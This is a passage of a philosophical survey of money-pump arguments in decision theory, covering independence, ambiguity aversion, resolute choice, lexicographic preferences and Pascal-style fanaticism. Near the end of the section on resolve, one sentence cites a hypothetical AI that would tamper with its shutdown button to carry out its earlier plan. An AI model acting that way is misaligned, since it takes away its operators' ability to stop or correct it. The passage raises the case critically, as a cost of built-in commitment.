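| Standard axiom | If X ≻ Y, then XpZ ≻ YpZ | Independence | Completeness, transitivity, and that a fee on one possible prize makes a lottery worse |
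| Strongest | X ≿ Y if and only if XpZ ≿ YpZ | Independence | The same as for the standard axiom, and that any fee makes an option worse |

Critics of independence can't easily reject the premises about fees. Gustafsson notes that Buchak, who defends the Allais preferences, accepts a stronger principle than either of the first two in the table. Completeness is more controversial. An agent might prefer X to Y but have a preferential gap between XpZ and YpZ, in which case the pumps alone don't force her to pay anything.

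*The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory* (Gustafsson 2020) argues for the weak version without fees or backward induction. To see how, we can remove node 1 from the contestant's tree. If she plans to swap, she follows a plan that she likes less than keeping the $1 million. If she plans not to swap, she must act against her preference at node 2. Either way, she does something she would rather not do, but this conflict doesn't guarantee that she loses money.

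Gustafsson also shows that the weak version of independence isn't enough for expected-utility theory. Suppose outcomes are good, neutral or "cancelling", and an agent values a prospect at its chance of a good outcome minus its chance of a cancelling one, or at zero if that would be negative. She prefers a good outcome to a neutral one. But if each is mixed with an even chance of a cancelling outcome, both prospects are worth zero, so she is indifferent. This violates the standard axiom, but her preference never reverses, so the Independence Money Pump doesn't apply directly. Gustafsson calls this theory implausible and uses it only as a counterexample.

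### Ambiguity aversion and unwelcome news

Ellsberg thought that someone could prefer known odds without "throwing away utility". Elga and Gustafsson argue that she can't, even if she doesn't follow Buchak's theory or any other particular rule. They assume that her preferences are complete and transitive, and that once she learns something, she ignores what would have happened if it were false.

Before the friend says whether a fair coin and the Lisbon weather "match", a bettor who dislikes ambiguity would rather bet on heads than on rain, and on tails than on no rain.

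- If they match, a bet on heads wins exactly when a bet on rain wins, so she no longer prefers heads to rain. She also no longer prefers tails to no rain.
- If they don't match, rain means tails. Choosing between heads and rain is now the same as choosing between heads and tails, and so is choosing between no rain and tails. If she ranks tails at least as high as heads, she no longer prefers heads to rain. If she ranks heads at least as high as tails, she no longer prefers tails to no rain.

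So she will lose at least one of her original preferences whatever the friend says, and an exploiter can charge her for this. Suppose she again puts the chance of rain between 30% and 70%, and follows the maximin rule, valuing each bet at its lowest expected value. A $100 bet on heads is worth $50 to her, and a $100 bet on rain is worth $30. She holds the bet on heads with a $1 charge attached, and after the friend speaks she can swap it for the bet on rain free of charge. After either message, she would put the chance of winning each bet between 30% and 70%, so she would swap to save the $1. She foresees this swap, and she now values the bet on rain at only $30 and the bet on heads at $49 after the charge. She will therefore pay almost $19 to keep the bet on heads and not hear the news. She could have kept it without paying the $19 by refusing the swap.

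Elga and Gustafsson's main pump works on sophisticated agents who dislike ambiguity, and a variant works on naive and myopic ones. The same method works on agents who prefer ambiguous bets. Earlier arguments covered fewer agents. In 2009, for example, Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed that naive agents who dislike ambiguity can make choices that leave them worse off whatever happens, but they said that sophisticated agents would avoid the losses in their examples.

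Elga and Gustafsson exclude people who use ambiguity only to break exact ties. These people would never pay even a small amount to avoid ambiguity, so they can behave just like expected-utility maximizers and lose nothing. Elga and Gustafsson also acknowledge that, to support their conclusion about irrationality, they would still need to show that suitable preferences are safe and answer the usual objections to money pumps.

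### Should we drop independence or ordering?

To allow choices like Allais's and Ellsberg's, we can give up either independence or "ordering", which requires agents to rank all their options. Seidenfeld (1988) compares the two in *Decision Theory Without “Independence” or Without “Ordering”*. According to an *Editors Note* in the journal that published it, he would give up ordering, because dropping independence leads to a kind of incoherence over time. Elga and Gustafsson explain that the agents he criticizes can make a series of choices that leaves them with a lottery they had considered worse than something they could have guaranteed themselves.

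An agent that gives up ordering but keeps independence avoids this conflict. Suppose she has several probability functions and prefers an option only if it has higher expected utility under all of them. If a swap meets that test after the draw, then the plan to make that swap also met it before the draw. She may face choices she can't rank, but the host can't rely on her preferences reversing. *Normal Form Backward Induction for Decision Trees with Coherent Lower Previsions* (2011) supports this contrast by showing that working backward through a tree is a valid way to find the acceptable plans under maximality and E-admissibility, but not under the maximin rule.

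Seidenfeld's argument depends on how an agent treats two options she ranks equal. Suppose there is a prize so good that the contestant gives it a utility of 4. She is indifferent between a coin toss for that prize and a sure $1 million, because 0.5² × 4 = 1. Now suppose she has $1 million, and there is a 50% chance that the host will let her swap it for the toss. If she plans to swap, she has a 75% chance of at least $1 million and a 25% chance of the great prize, so the plan is worth

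0.75² × 1 + 0.25² × 3 = 0.75.

If she plans not to swap, her plan is worth 1. Seidenfeld assumes that an acceptable plan stays acceptable when an option at a choice node is replaced with another the agent ranks equally. The contestant would deny this, because the replacement reduces the plan's value by a quarter. She could also keep the $1 million at the later node without acting against any preference.

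Seidenfeld offered a separate proof of his assumption to avoid begging the question. Rabinowicz objected that the proof is invalid, and Seidenfeld replied that it covers only agents whose preferences stay stable. In *Preference stability and substitution of indifferents* (2000), Rabinowicz defends his objection by clarifying what stability means. In *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* (2010), Katie Steele agrees that the central issue is how to treat future choices between equally ranked options, but she finds the argument more persuasive than its critics do. She also considers how they might still resist it.

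An exploiter can avoid the dispute by making the great prize slightly better. The contestant would then prefer the toss when the time came, but would pay nearly $250,000 beforehand to prevent the offer.

### How large can the bill get?

The Allais version of the pump costs the contestant less than 1% of her $1 million, but the coin-toss version costs her almost 25%. More generally, suppose the host makes his offer with probability p, and it gives her a probability q of a prize just good enough to make her swap. With r(p) = p², she will pay almost

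2p(1 − p)(1 − q) × $1 million

to avoid it. The fee approaches half her money when p is one-half and q is close to zero. But q can be that small only if she values some prize enormously. Even a 10% chance would tempt her only if the prize was worth a hundred times as much to her as $1 million.

An agent who violates only independence is harder to exploit repeatedly than one with cyclic preferences. *Money pumping* distinguishes "strong" pumps, which return both sides to exactly where they started, from "weak" ones, which return the agent to the result she would have had without trading. Cyclic preferences allow a strong pump, so the exploiter can immediately start again. If an agent violates only independence, the pump is weak, and each round needs a new lottery because the uncertainty in the old one has been resolved.

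New lotteries are easy to arrange, though. Suppose the contestant will win $1 million on each of 100 shows, faces the Allais version of the pump each time, and has utilities that add up across shows. If she learns the result of each show before the next begins, her past winnings don't affect her choice. Reasoning backward, she pays on every show, for a total of up to $990,000 out of $100 million. The total grows with the number of shows but never exceeds 0.99% of the money at stake.

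The host could instead run many rounds on the same $1 million, deducting each fee from it. As her money shrinks, a chance at $5 million becomes more attractive, so she pays less to avoid it. If she foresees every round, she pays a total of about $87,000 over 10 rounds and $315,000 over 100. The total never exceeds about $331,000, because she would prefer the draw if she had less than $669,000 left. The host can avoid this limit by shrinking the prize too. If the prize is always worth twice what she would otherwise finish with, he can take 0.99% of her remaining money each round, which leaves her with about $370,000 after 100 rounds.

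Her losses over separate shows depend on her deciding about them one at a time. Suppose she must decide before the first show whether to lock in her winnings on every show or on none, and she judges each option by its total winnings. With two shows, she would pay only about $240 in total to lock in. With three, she would pay nothing, because locking in is worth 3 and taking the gambles whenever they come up is worth about 3.02. A bad total becomes less likely with more shows, so her caution matters less. But if she can reconsider after each result, she will again pay up to $9,900 on the last show, and therefore on all the others.

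## How much protection does sticking to a plan give?

The game-show contestant will pay the host up to $9,900 to stop making offers, and the job candidate will pay the dean for the same reason. Neither trusts themselves to refuse a later offer, so both are buying a commitment device, something that stops a person from changing course, like the ropes that hold Ulysses to the mast. In *The feasibility of resolute choice* (1990), a chapter of his book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, the philosopher Edward McClennen points out that people who plan around their own future choices will sometimes pay an entrepreneur for such a device. They could do better, whatever happens, by sticking to their plan without paying anyone.

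### Carrying out the plan that was best at the start

McClennen's resolute agent compares the final results of the available plans, picks a plan with an acceptable result, and follows it even where the agent would otherwise deviate. The contestant's best plan is to pay nothing and refuse the swap, which leaves her with the full $1 million whichever ticket the host draws. In the Upfront Money Pump, where the dean asks for money first, the candidate can plan to refuse every offer. He then never pays, and he keeps A at the last node even though he prefers C to A there.

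In the preceding chapter, *Formalizing a pragmatic perspective*, McClennen argues that an agent can break independence, or the requirement to rank options consistently, without choosing a plan that is worse than another whatever happens. But people with Allais preferences have to give up something. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, lists three principles that they can't all satisfy. Applied to the contestant, they work out like this:

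| Chooser | What she does | Principle she gives up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Naive | Plans to refuse the swap, then accepts it | Dynamic consistency: choose later as you planned to |
| Sophisticated | Pays the host before the draw | Reduction: judge a plan only by the odds it gives you of each outcome |
| Resolute | Refuses to pay, then refuses the swap | Consequentialism: judge each later choice as if the rest of the tree had never existed |

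In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, Machina (1989) recommends the same behavior as McClennen for a different reason. On his view, a risk that someone has run still counts after it has passed. At node 2, the contestant should therefore still include the 89% chance of keeping $1 million in her calculation. She then compares a sure $1 million, worth 1 to her, with lottery 2, worth 0.9901, just as she did before the draw. If she left the 89% out, she would compare 1 with 1.65 and swap.

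Machina's example is a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than pick one herself. The coin lands heads, which means Abigail gets the treat. If the toss no longer mattered once it was over, the mother would want to toss again. It seems sensible for her to remember that Benjamin has already had his chance.

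Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, so Abigail getting the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from Abigail getting it because her mother picked her. Once we describe the outcomes fully, the mother can judge them without considering parts of the tree she can no longer reach. This reply weakens Machina's case for the contestant, because the 89% chance she had before the draw doesn't make her $1 million fairer, or better in any other way, unless she would feel regret or something like it.

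Machina's approach also allows less freedom than it seems to. Border and Segal (1994) prove in *Dynamic Consistency Implies Approximately Expected Utility Preferences* that if an agent of this kind has differentiable preferences, its preferences after a sufficiently unlikely event are arbitrarily close to an expected-utility maximizer's. The contestant shows the same pattern. If she ignores the past, she will swap her $1 million for a 10/11 chance of any prize worth more than 1.21 times as much to her. If she counts the risk she has already run, the prize must be worth about 3 times as much if she had an 11% chance of getting the offer, and 23 times as much if she had a 1% chance. As that chance approaches zero, she behaves like an expected-utility maximizer who places no value on winning more than $1 million.

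### Five ways to be resolute

Critics of resolute choice ask what happens in the agent's mind at the node where it wants to deviate from its plan. Gustafsson distinguishes six answers. One, the conservative rule, doesn't help the candidate because it lets him drop a plan as soon as he prefers to. Any of the other five could stop him from paying the dean.

The candidate could keep A even though he prefers C. Gustafsson objects that the candidate's preferences already take into account everything he cares about, so he has no reason to choose A. The best reply is that he has A only because he is someone who sticks to plans. If he weren't, he would have paid the dean at the start, and he likes that result less than A.

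The candidate could change his preferences when he adopts the plan, so that he prefers A to C by the last node. McClennen described resolve this way in 1990. Gustafsson objects that if the candidate has to acquire new preferences to be safe, the old ones still look irrational. An agent that only wants to keep its money can accept this. Gustafsson also argues that refusing the dean's offer while changing one's preferences is a different option from just refusing it, so it needs its own branch in the decision tree, possibly with a lower payoff. If the change is worse for the candidate than losing the dean's fee, he will pay the fee. Rabinowicz had already answered a similar point by saying that a resolute agent "is not a robot". The agent still has to decide at each node whether to continue, so adopting a plan isn't a single move.

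A third possibility is that adopting the plan makes the candidate unable to deviate. But someone who plans to refuse an offer can usually still accept it. If the candidate removes that ability with a commitment device, Gustafsson counts this as another extra option. The reply is that commitment devices work, so someone trying to limit losses should look at the price. If the candidate can pay $5 to sign a binding promise to refuse all further contracts, he has no reason to pay the dean $20.

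McClennen later considered a fourth version, in which the candidate still prefers C to A, but his second-order preference for being steadfast overrides that preference. Gustafsson replies that if steadfastness matters that much to the candidate, it should already be part of his overall preferences.

The fifth version responds by letting the candidate care how he reaches an outcome, so that he prefers "A, as planned" to "C, by breaking my plan". Gustafsson doubts that this preference is rational, because the candidate's reasons for adopting the plan no longer apply at the last node, and having adopted it isn't itself a reason to follow it. If the candidate cared at node 3 of the dean's original scheme that A used to be free, he would be caring about a sunk cost. Robert Nozick argued in 1993 that people shouldn't always ignore sunk costs, although Gustafsson cites a rebuttal. Whether or not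 the preference is rational, a candidate who has it keeps his money, as does the one who hates being swindled.

According to Rabinowicz, McClennen wrote in 1997 that the right account would probably combine changed preferences, removed options and second-order preferences, but admitted he hadn't worked it out. An agent that only wants to avoid losses doesn't need to settle on one account. In most of these versions, the candidate does what he most wants, or the only thing he can do, when the time comes. Only the first version requires him to act against his overall preference, and most of the dispute about rationality concerns that version.

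### Is it irrational to keep a plan you would rather drop?

David Gauthier's defense of plan-keeping begins with a story from David Hume about two farmers. One farmer's crop ripens first, and his neighbor will help harvest it only if he expects help in return. If the first farmer always does what he prefers at the time, he won't return the favor. His neighbor can predict this, so each harvests alone. Both would be better off if the first farmer could make a promise and keep it.

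*Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) explains Gauthier's test for when to keep such a promise. The farmer should keep his promise if doing so leaves him no worse off than if he had never made it, even though breaking it would now be better still. The test also applies to resolutions. The candidate ends up with A without paying for it, as he otherwise would have. The contestant ends up with $1 million, when she would otherwise have paid up to $9,900 of it to the host. Both pass the test, and both do better, whatever happens, than a sophisticated chooser in the same position.

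Gustafsson answers that this comparison comes too late. The plan serves the candidate well when he adopts it, because the alternative then is to pay the dean, but at the last node the alternative is C, which he prefers.

Gauthier compares two kinds of agent, while Gustafsson compares two acts by the same agent. An agent can benefit from being someone who keeps plans even if a particular act of plan-keeping is irrational. Gauthier's comparison is the relevant one for measuring losses, because the dean collects a fee from only one of the two kinds of agent. Rabinowicz similarly considers self-control over time desirable, but he doesn't think rationality requires it, since what it is rational to do now can't depend on whether one can control one's later choices.

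Resolute agents don't always do better whatever happens, though. Lotito discusses a game that McClennen adapted from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. A player can take a safe ticket that pays $2,401 with a probability of 34% and $1 otherwise. If she declines it, she has a 34% chance of being offered a choice between $2,400 for sure and a 33/34 chance of $2,500, and otherwise gets nothing. Like many people, she prefers the sure $2,400 to the 33/34 chance of $2,500, but prefers a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. If the same draw decides every case, the results are:

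| Player | 33% | 1% | 66% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive: sets out for $2,500, then takes $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |
| Sophisticated: takes the safe ticket | $2,401 | $2,401 | $1 |
| Resolute: sets out for $2,500 and sticks to it | $2,500 | $0 | $0 |

The naive player always ends up with $1 less than the sophisticated one. The resolute player beats the sophisticated one by $99 a third of the time and does worse otherwise. She gets the gamble she liked best at the start, but she can't defend her resolve by saying it always leaves her better off.

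She also fails Gauthier's test. When the $2,400 offer comes, she knows that without her resolution she would now have $2,401, which she prefers to a 33/34 chance of $2,500. The test therefore allows her to drop the plan. If she is going to drop it, she should take the safe ticket at the start. Gauthier's test protects people from paying for what they could have kept for free, but it doesn't guarantee that they can carry out their favorite plan.

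The case for resolve is also weaker when an agent's preferences change. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* describes someone who wants to watch one episode of a TV show during a coffee break. After one episode she will want a second, and after the second she will wish she had stopped at one. If she is sophisticated, she foresees this and watches nothing. At every moment she would rather watch one episode than none, so keeping a resolution to stop at one seems better than watching nothing. But after the first episode, the best plan by her own standards is to watch two, so we can't say that a policy of stopping at one serves her preferences best.

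The candidate and the contestant avoid this problem because their preferences stay the same throughout. He always prefers A to A minus a fee, and she always prefers $1 million to $1 million minus a fee. The TV watcher might also have a stable standard if her preference for a second episode doesn't reflect what she cares about. Stopping at one episode is then best by that standard, and she doesn't need a special argument for sticking to her plan.

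### What does resolve cost?

An agent must choose a plan before it can stick to one. This is easy for the contestant, who gives every plan a number and finds that keeping $1 million scores highest. It is harder for the candidate, who considers every contract worse than some other contract. Rabinowicz points out that if no contract is worth choosing from the full list, a resolute candidate has no plan he can justify. McClennen avoids this problem by assuming that some option is always acceptable.

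Whether a resolute candidate avoids paying also depends on the rule the candidate uses to choose from a cycle. The Uncovered-Choice Rule excludes A−, so a resolute candidate who uses it never plans to pay. Gustafsson also mentions an older rule by Thomas Schwartz, which permits every option in the smallest sets whose members are not beaten by any option outside the set. A beats A−, A− beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so the only such set contains all four, and the rule permits A−. A resolute candidate who follows it might plan from the start to pay the dean, and then do so.

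Howard Sobel raises another difficulty, which Rabinowicz reports. As the candidate becomes convinced that he will choose one contract, another may start to look better. If that happens with every contract, he may never be able to settle on a plan.

The contestant can easily choose her plan, but she may struggle to keep it. At node 2, the gamble is worth 0.65 more to her than the $1 million she holds. The fee she avoided was worth at most 0.0099 on the same scale. To save that fee, she must resist a temptation about 66 times as large.

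Jaffray (1999), in *Rational Decision Making With Imprecise Probabilities*, designs a procedure for people who can stick to a plan only up to a point. He imagines a conference among a person's "selves", one for each decision node. As parts of the same mind, they can't bluff or hide their intentions, which should make it easier for them to cooperate. Each self will sacrifice up to a certain amount so that together they can avoid any plan that is worse than another in every case. The procedure first removes such plans. It then works backward through the decision tree and, at each node, removes any plan that would require too large a sacrifice there.

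For the contestant, the first step removes the plan to pay the host, because refusing every offer is better whatever happens. She can then plan to keep her $1 million if her limit at node 2 is at least 0.65; otherwise she has to plan to swap. If she swaps, she still doesn't pay the host, but she gets lottery 2, which she would have paid to avoid. In other trees, the procedure may rule out every plan.

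People can also be unsure how strong their resolve is. Rabinowicz's solution, which he calls wise choice, is to consider only plans one expects to carry out. The contestant could instead estimate the chance that she will stick to her plan, and treat giving in as one more risk.

| Chance that she refuses the swap | Most she would pay to end the offers |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | $9,900 |
| 50% | $7,475 |
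| 90% | About $1,900 |
| 100% | $0 |

Resolve that works only half the time therefore saves her just a quarter of the maximum fee.

Overconfidence does little harm in some money pumps. If the candidate refuses the first two offers in the Upfront Money Pump and then gives in, he gets C, which he prefers to both A and A−. In the dean's original scheme, giving in costs him only the fee. But overconfidence can be disastrous in other cases. Lotito retells Peter Hammond's example of someone who would like to try an addictive drug and then stop. She would rather abstain than become an addict, but once she starts, she will want to continue. Suppose that trying the drug and stopping is worth 1 to her, abstaining is worth 0, and addiction is worth −99. Abstaining then has the higher expected value unless she is more than 99% sure that she will stop.

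Sticking to a plan can also be a mistake when circumstances change. As Lotito defines it, dynamic consistency requires people to keep to their plans only if they get no new information. If the candidate plans to keep the full professorship and then learns that the university is about to close, he can reconsider without being irresolute. Changes in values are harder to deal with. If he has come to care more about salary than rank, and the change is lasting, a plan based on his old values may no longer serve him. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* calls this being moved by the "dead hand of the past". A resolute agent needs some way to tell such a change from a passing temptation, or it will keep some plans that it should drop.

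A person has to find the resolve to keep to a plan at each node, but a designer could build a machine that does so automatically. Lotito describes a mechanism from McClennen's analysis that makes all the choices in a plan once the agent has selected it. A machine with this mechanism has no choice to make when later offers come, so it can't give in to them. Gustafsson would say that it faces a different decision problem from the candidate's. Even so, if the designer installed the mechanism before the dean arrived, the dean can't charge the machine for adopting it.

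Without such a mechanism, an agent may have trouble trusting itself. The essay *agents can get stuck in self distrusting equilibria* models an agent's successive "temporal instances" as players in a game and gives an example in which they settle into a stable pattern of punishing one another. The author conjectures that a shared identity, expressed as consistent behavior over time, can help them cooperate.

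Built-in resolve has the opposite problem, because the machine also keeps plans its operators would want it to drop. Wentworth's AI, for example, would still tamper with its shutdown button if it had to carry out the plan it made the night before.

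## Can lexicographic and other discontinuous preferences be exploited?

Planning ahead, sticking to plans and remembering refused options can protect an agent from being exploited through a series of offers. They don't protect an agent that violates continuity, because the schemes against it take only one offer. But the agent gets something for its money, so it's less clear that anyone is exploiting it.

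A father who would give up $100 for any chance of a cure for his daughter, however small, breaks continuity. Let A be a cure, B be no cure but an extra $100, and C be neither. Continuity requires some lottery between A and C to be worse than B, but he prefers every such lottery to B. The person who won't risk death for a second candy bar breaks continuity in the opposite way, because she prefers one candy bar to every lottery between two candy bars and death. Gustafsson shows that an agent that satisfies the other three axioms can break continuity only in these two ways.

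Both people have lexicographic preferences. The name comes from dictionaries, which order words by their first letter and use the second letter only to break ties. The father considers money only when two options give his daughter exactly the same chance of a cure.

### Two pumps with a single offer

Gustafsson calls his two schemes the Lexi-Optimist Pump and the Lexi-Pessimist Pump. Here is how they would work on the father and the candy lover.

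| | Lexi-Optimist Pump | Lexi-Pessimist Pump |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the agent has | $100 and no chance of a cure | Two candy bars and a one-in-a-billion risk of death |
| What the agent pays | $100 | Half a candy bar |
| What the agent gets | A one-in-a-billion chance of a cure | No risk of death |

Both agents accept. The father prefers any chance of a cure to $100, and the candy lover prefers one safe bar to two with a risk attached, so she is happy to keep one and a half safe ones. Both would give up just as much if the probability were one in a trillion. An expected-utility maximizer would pay less for a chance at a given prize as its probability fell, and eventually less than a cent.

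Still, as Gustafsson acknowledges, neither scheme is quite a money pump. The job candidate pays the dean and ends up with the contract he started with. The father almost certainly gets nothing for his $100, but he buys a chance he values, and the seller takes a small risk of having to provide the cure.

Kosonen (2022) points out in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* that it makes no difference here whether an agent is myopic, resolute or self-regulating, because the agent has no later choices to consider.

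### Is it irrational to pay for almost nothing?

To call these agents irrational, Gustafsson needs a new premise, the *principle of limit unexploitability*. Suppose an agent knows what offers it faces and could end up with X by refusing them all. Under the principle, a rational agent doesn't then follow a plan that is arbitrarily likely to leave it with X minus a fixed fee. Gustafsson grants that the principle may be less plausible than the ban on sure losses, but he still finds it compelling.

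A single purchase can't show that someone violates the limit principle. A woman who pays $1 for a one-in-a-million chance of a cure satisfies it if she would refuse to pay $1 once the odds became long enough. A father who would pay the same fee at any odds violates it. But a seller has to offer him some particular odds, so he always gets some chance of a cure for his money. An agent that objects only to paying for nothing could therefore accept the ban on sure losses and reject the limit principle.

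Gustafsson considers the reply that the father may value a cure infinitely more than money. In that case, the father should be willing to pay any finite amount, not just $100, for any increase in the chance of a cure, which Gustafsson says "seems fanatic". But he accepts in a footnote that infinite differences in preference might justify such behavior. He concludes that his argument seems compelling if the agent has no rationally permissible infinite differences in preference.

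This is a large concession. If an agent satisfies the other three axioms, breaking continuity means having infinite differences in preference. Someone who thinks such differences can be rational has little reason to accept the limit principle, while anyone who disagrees already rejects the father's preferences.

### Lists of utilities

The mathematician Melvin Hausner worked out in 1954 what remains of expected-utility theory without continuity. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, state his theorem using the strongest version of independence, on which mixing two options with a third never changes how they compare. An agent satisfies completeness, transitivity and this version of independence if and only if its preferences fit a list of expected utilities, which it compares in order. For two lists u and v of length d,

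u beats v if, for some k ≤ d, u₁ = v₁, …, uₖ₋₁ = vₖ₋₁ and uₖ > vₖ.

If d is 1, this is ordinary expected-utility theory. The father needs two entries, the first for his daughter's chance of a cure and the second for his expected money. Keeping $100 gives him (0, 100), and a ticket with a one-in-a-billion chance of a cure gives him (0.000000001, 0). The ticket has the higher first entry, so he chooses it without comparing the second entries.

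Many different lists fit the same preferences, because we can add any multiple of the first entry to the second. For example, we could add $1 million or $1 billion to the father's second entry for each cure, and he would make the same choices. His preferences therefore don't determine a dollar value for a cure.

*A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* derives Hausner's theorem more simply. It also explains where the order of priority comes from by sorting the intervals between an agent's options into classes that correspond to the levels of the list.

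Shakerinava and colleagues apply the theorem to machines that learn from rewards. Their "Safety First" axiom describes an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every safe alternative. If ordinary continuity holds among the safe outcomes, two numbers are enough to represent the utility of each outcome. A safe outcome gets (0, its ordinary utility), and the unsafe one gets (−1, 0). In their example, a machine moves through a small grid where some squares carry a risk of an unsafe outcome. From one square, it gives up a high reward to take a safer route. From another, both routes are equally safe, so it takes the one with the higher reward.

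### Why there is no sure loss

An agent that breaks only continuity can make a plan without later preferring to depart from it. If a swap looks better when the agent reaches it, independence ensures that a plan including the swap also looked better at the start. Shakerinava and colleagues prove a result of this kind for lexicographic agents in finite environments. Given a condition like the usual discounting of future rewards, choosing the best action at every step produces the best overall plan, as it does for an ordinary expected-utility maximizer.

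This is enough to rule out a sure loss in any finite decision tree with known probabilities. A sure loss means ending up with X minus a fee when another plan would have left the agent with X, and an agent that prefers X to X minus a fee would have chosen that other plan. So the father can spend all his money on tiny chances, but a seller can't charge him for something he could have had for free.

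Researchers have paid less attention to money pumps against discontinuous preferences than to other money pumps, and some of the work is unpublished. The research center THEMA lists a 2005 working paper by the economist Eric Danan, *Money pumps for incomplete and discontinuous preferences*. Gustafsson cites Kacper Kowalczyk's 2020 manuscript *Pumping Discontinuity* for the result that a rule called *Stochastic Leximin* satisfies the three axioms other than continuity and never leads to a sure loss.

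An agent that follows Stochastic Leximin prefers whichever of two prospects has the smaller chance of the worst possible outcome. If those chances are equal, it compares the chances of the second-worst outcome, and so on. It is indifferent only if both prospects give each level of outcome the same chance. (Gustafsson's printed definition reverses the inequality, which would make the agent prefer the greater chance of the worst outcome.) These chances form another of Hausner's ordered lists, with one entry for each level of outcome.

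An agent like this can avoid every sure loss and still do very badly. Suppose it holds a ticket with a 999,999 in a million chance of paying $1,000, which otherwise pays nothing. It would sell the ticket for $1, because doing so removes the risk of ending up with nothing. If it held 100 such tickets with independent draws, it would sell them all for a total of $100, although keeping them would give it a 99.99% chance of $100,000. Keeping them would leave it with less than $100 only if all 100 tickets failed, which has a one in 10⁶⁰⁰ chance of happening. Unlike the game-show contestant, this agent doesn't become less cautious when it judges many gambles together.

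### Is the father ruined, or getting what he wants?

Suppose someone sells the father $1 tickets, each with an independent chance of a cure, and he buys 10,000 of them.

| Chance per ticket | Chance of a cure for $10,000 | Average cost per cure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One in a million | About 1% | $1 million |
| One in a billion | About one in 100,000 | $1 billion |
| One in a trillion | About one in 100 million | $1 trillion |

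In the first row, he will probably lose his $10,000, but that is hardly ruin, since many parents would gladly pay that much for a 1% chance of saving their child. If 10,000 fathers did the same, they would spend $100 million and cure about 100 children. The tickets in the third row look much worse, but he would buy them just as readily. He would even spend his last dollar on one of them if he had no better way to help his daughter.

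That last condition gives him some protection. Both of Gustafsson's pumps treat the fee as a loss in a lower-ranked good. But the father could use his money to consult another doctor or pay for medical research, so $100 also buys some chance of a cure. He will refuse a one-in-a-billion ticket if he could buy a better chance elsewhere for the same price. He will also keep enough money to stay healthy and go on earning. A seller can therefore take all his money only by offering him the best chance of a cure that the money can buy.

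But this also means his lower priorities rarely affect his choices. Almost every dollar and every hour could slightly change his daughter's chances, and exact ties are rare outside examples like the machine on its grid. If he followed his preferences strictly, he would never buy a concert ticket for its own sake. He would act like someone who cared only about the cure, and ignoring his other goals would make his decisions simpler. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that lexicographic goals suit only cases where one goal can't be traded for another, and that such cases may be uncommon.

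Whether this is a loss depends on whether he really has these preferences. If he does, he is getting what he wants at a very high price. If he would be horrified to learn that he had spent his savings on a one-in-100-million chance, he probably puts some finite value on a cure and has never had to work out how much. People who say they would never risk their lives for $10, but cross the street to pick it up, may also have mistaken a value they never worked out for an infinite one.

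### Steep utilities and fanaticism

A mother who values a cure at $10 million, and every dollar equally, satisfies all four axioms. She buys the one-in-a-million tickets and refuses the others. But the axioms don't limit how much she may value a cure. Suppose every offer changes the odds by at least one in a billion and costs at most $1 million. If she values a cure at more than $1 quadrillion, she will accept every offer that improves the odds, as the father does, and could lose everything he could without breaking any axiom.

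An agent whose utilities have no upper limit can do even worse. In the puzzle *Pascal's Mugging*, a stranger asks for a little money and promises a thousand quadrillion happy days in return. The victim thinks he is almost certainly lying. But if she thinks there is any chance he can deliver whatever he promises, he can keep increasing the reward until paying him has the higher expected utility. Kosonen calls the general pattern *probability fanaticism*: for any tiny probability p and any finite utility u, some utility U is so large that a chance p of U is better than getting u for sure.

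In Kosonen's story *Pascal's Hell*, Satan offers to toss a biased coin. Heads brings an enormous number of happy planets, and tails brings fifty years of agony for everyone on Earth, after which he returns with the same offer. Even if people accept all 20 million offers, the chance of ever getting heads is one in a googolplex (a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). An expected-utility maximizer with unbounded utilities accepts every time, because Satan can make the prize large enough to outweigh a billion years of almost certain torment. Kosonen uses the story against the argument that maximizing expected utility works out well in the long run, since here it will almost certainly turn out badly.

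The father will pay the same amount for the same prize at any odds, whereas the mugger must offer this agent a larger prize as the odds get longer. This difference matters little once the agent has paid the mugger, since both give up their money.

### Do the repairs make things worse?

An agent with a strict priority could instead set a limit on risk. Suppose a worker takes the best-paid option among those with at most a one-in-10,000 risk of death. She prefers an office job with no risk at $50,000 to a mining job with a two-in-10,000 risk at $200,000. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether she gets a new job or stays in her current one, which is safe. A coin toss for the mining job carries a one-in-10,000 risk and pays better on average, so she prefers it to a coin toss for the office job, which breaks independence.

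The Independence Money Pump therefore works on her. If she holds the coin toss for the mining job, she will pay in advance to stop anyone from offering her the office job when she wins. Shakerinava and colleagues note that goals with such limits violate both independence and continuity, and that the best policy may require choosing at random. The worker would like to toss a coin between the mine and the office, since that meets her limit and pays $125,000 on average. But if the toss comes up for the mine, she will no longer want to go.

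Another fix is to treat small differences in the top priority as ties. This can leave the worker even worse off if she applies it to one pair of options at a time. Suppose she ignores any difference in risk of up to one in 10,000.

| Job | Risk of death per 10,000 | Salary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | $50,000 |
| 2 | 0.6 | $60,000 |
| 3 | 1.2 | $70,000 |

She prefers job 2 to job 1 and job 3 to job 2 because of the pay, but job 1 to job 3 because of the risk. These preferences are cyclic, so the dean can charge her and give her nothing in return, whereas her strict priority exposed her only to pumps that gave her something.

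Some philosophers recommend ignoring tiny probabilities. Kosonen calls this *probability discounting* and cites Bradley Monton, who thinks we ought to do it, and Nicholas Smith, who thinks it is permissible. In the simplest version, an agent ignores every outcome whose probability is below some threshold and maximizes expected utility over the rest.

Suppose the mother who values a cure at $10 million ignores chances below one in a million. A ticket with exactly that chance of the cure is worth $10 to her, and one with a slightly smaller chance is worth nothing. She would pay almost $10 to raise her chance from 0.999999 in a million to one in a million, an increase of one in a trillion. Without the threshold, she would pay a thousandth of a cent for that increase. She therefore breaks continuity in the same way as the candy lover, and the Lexi-Pessimist Pump works on her.

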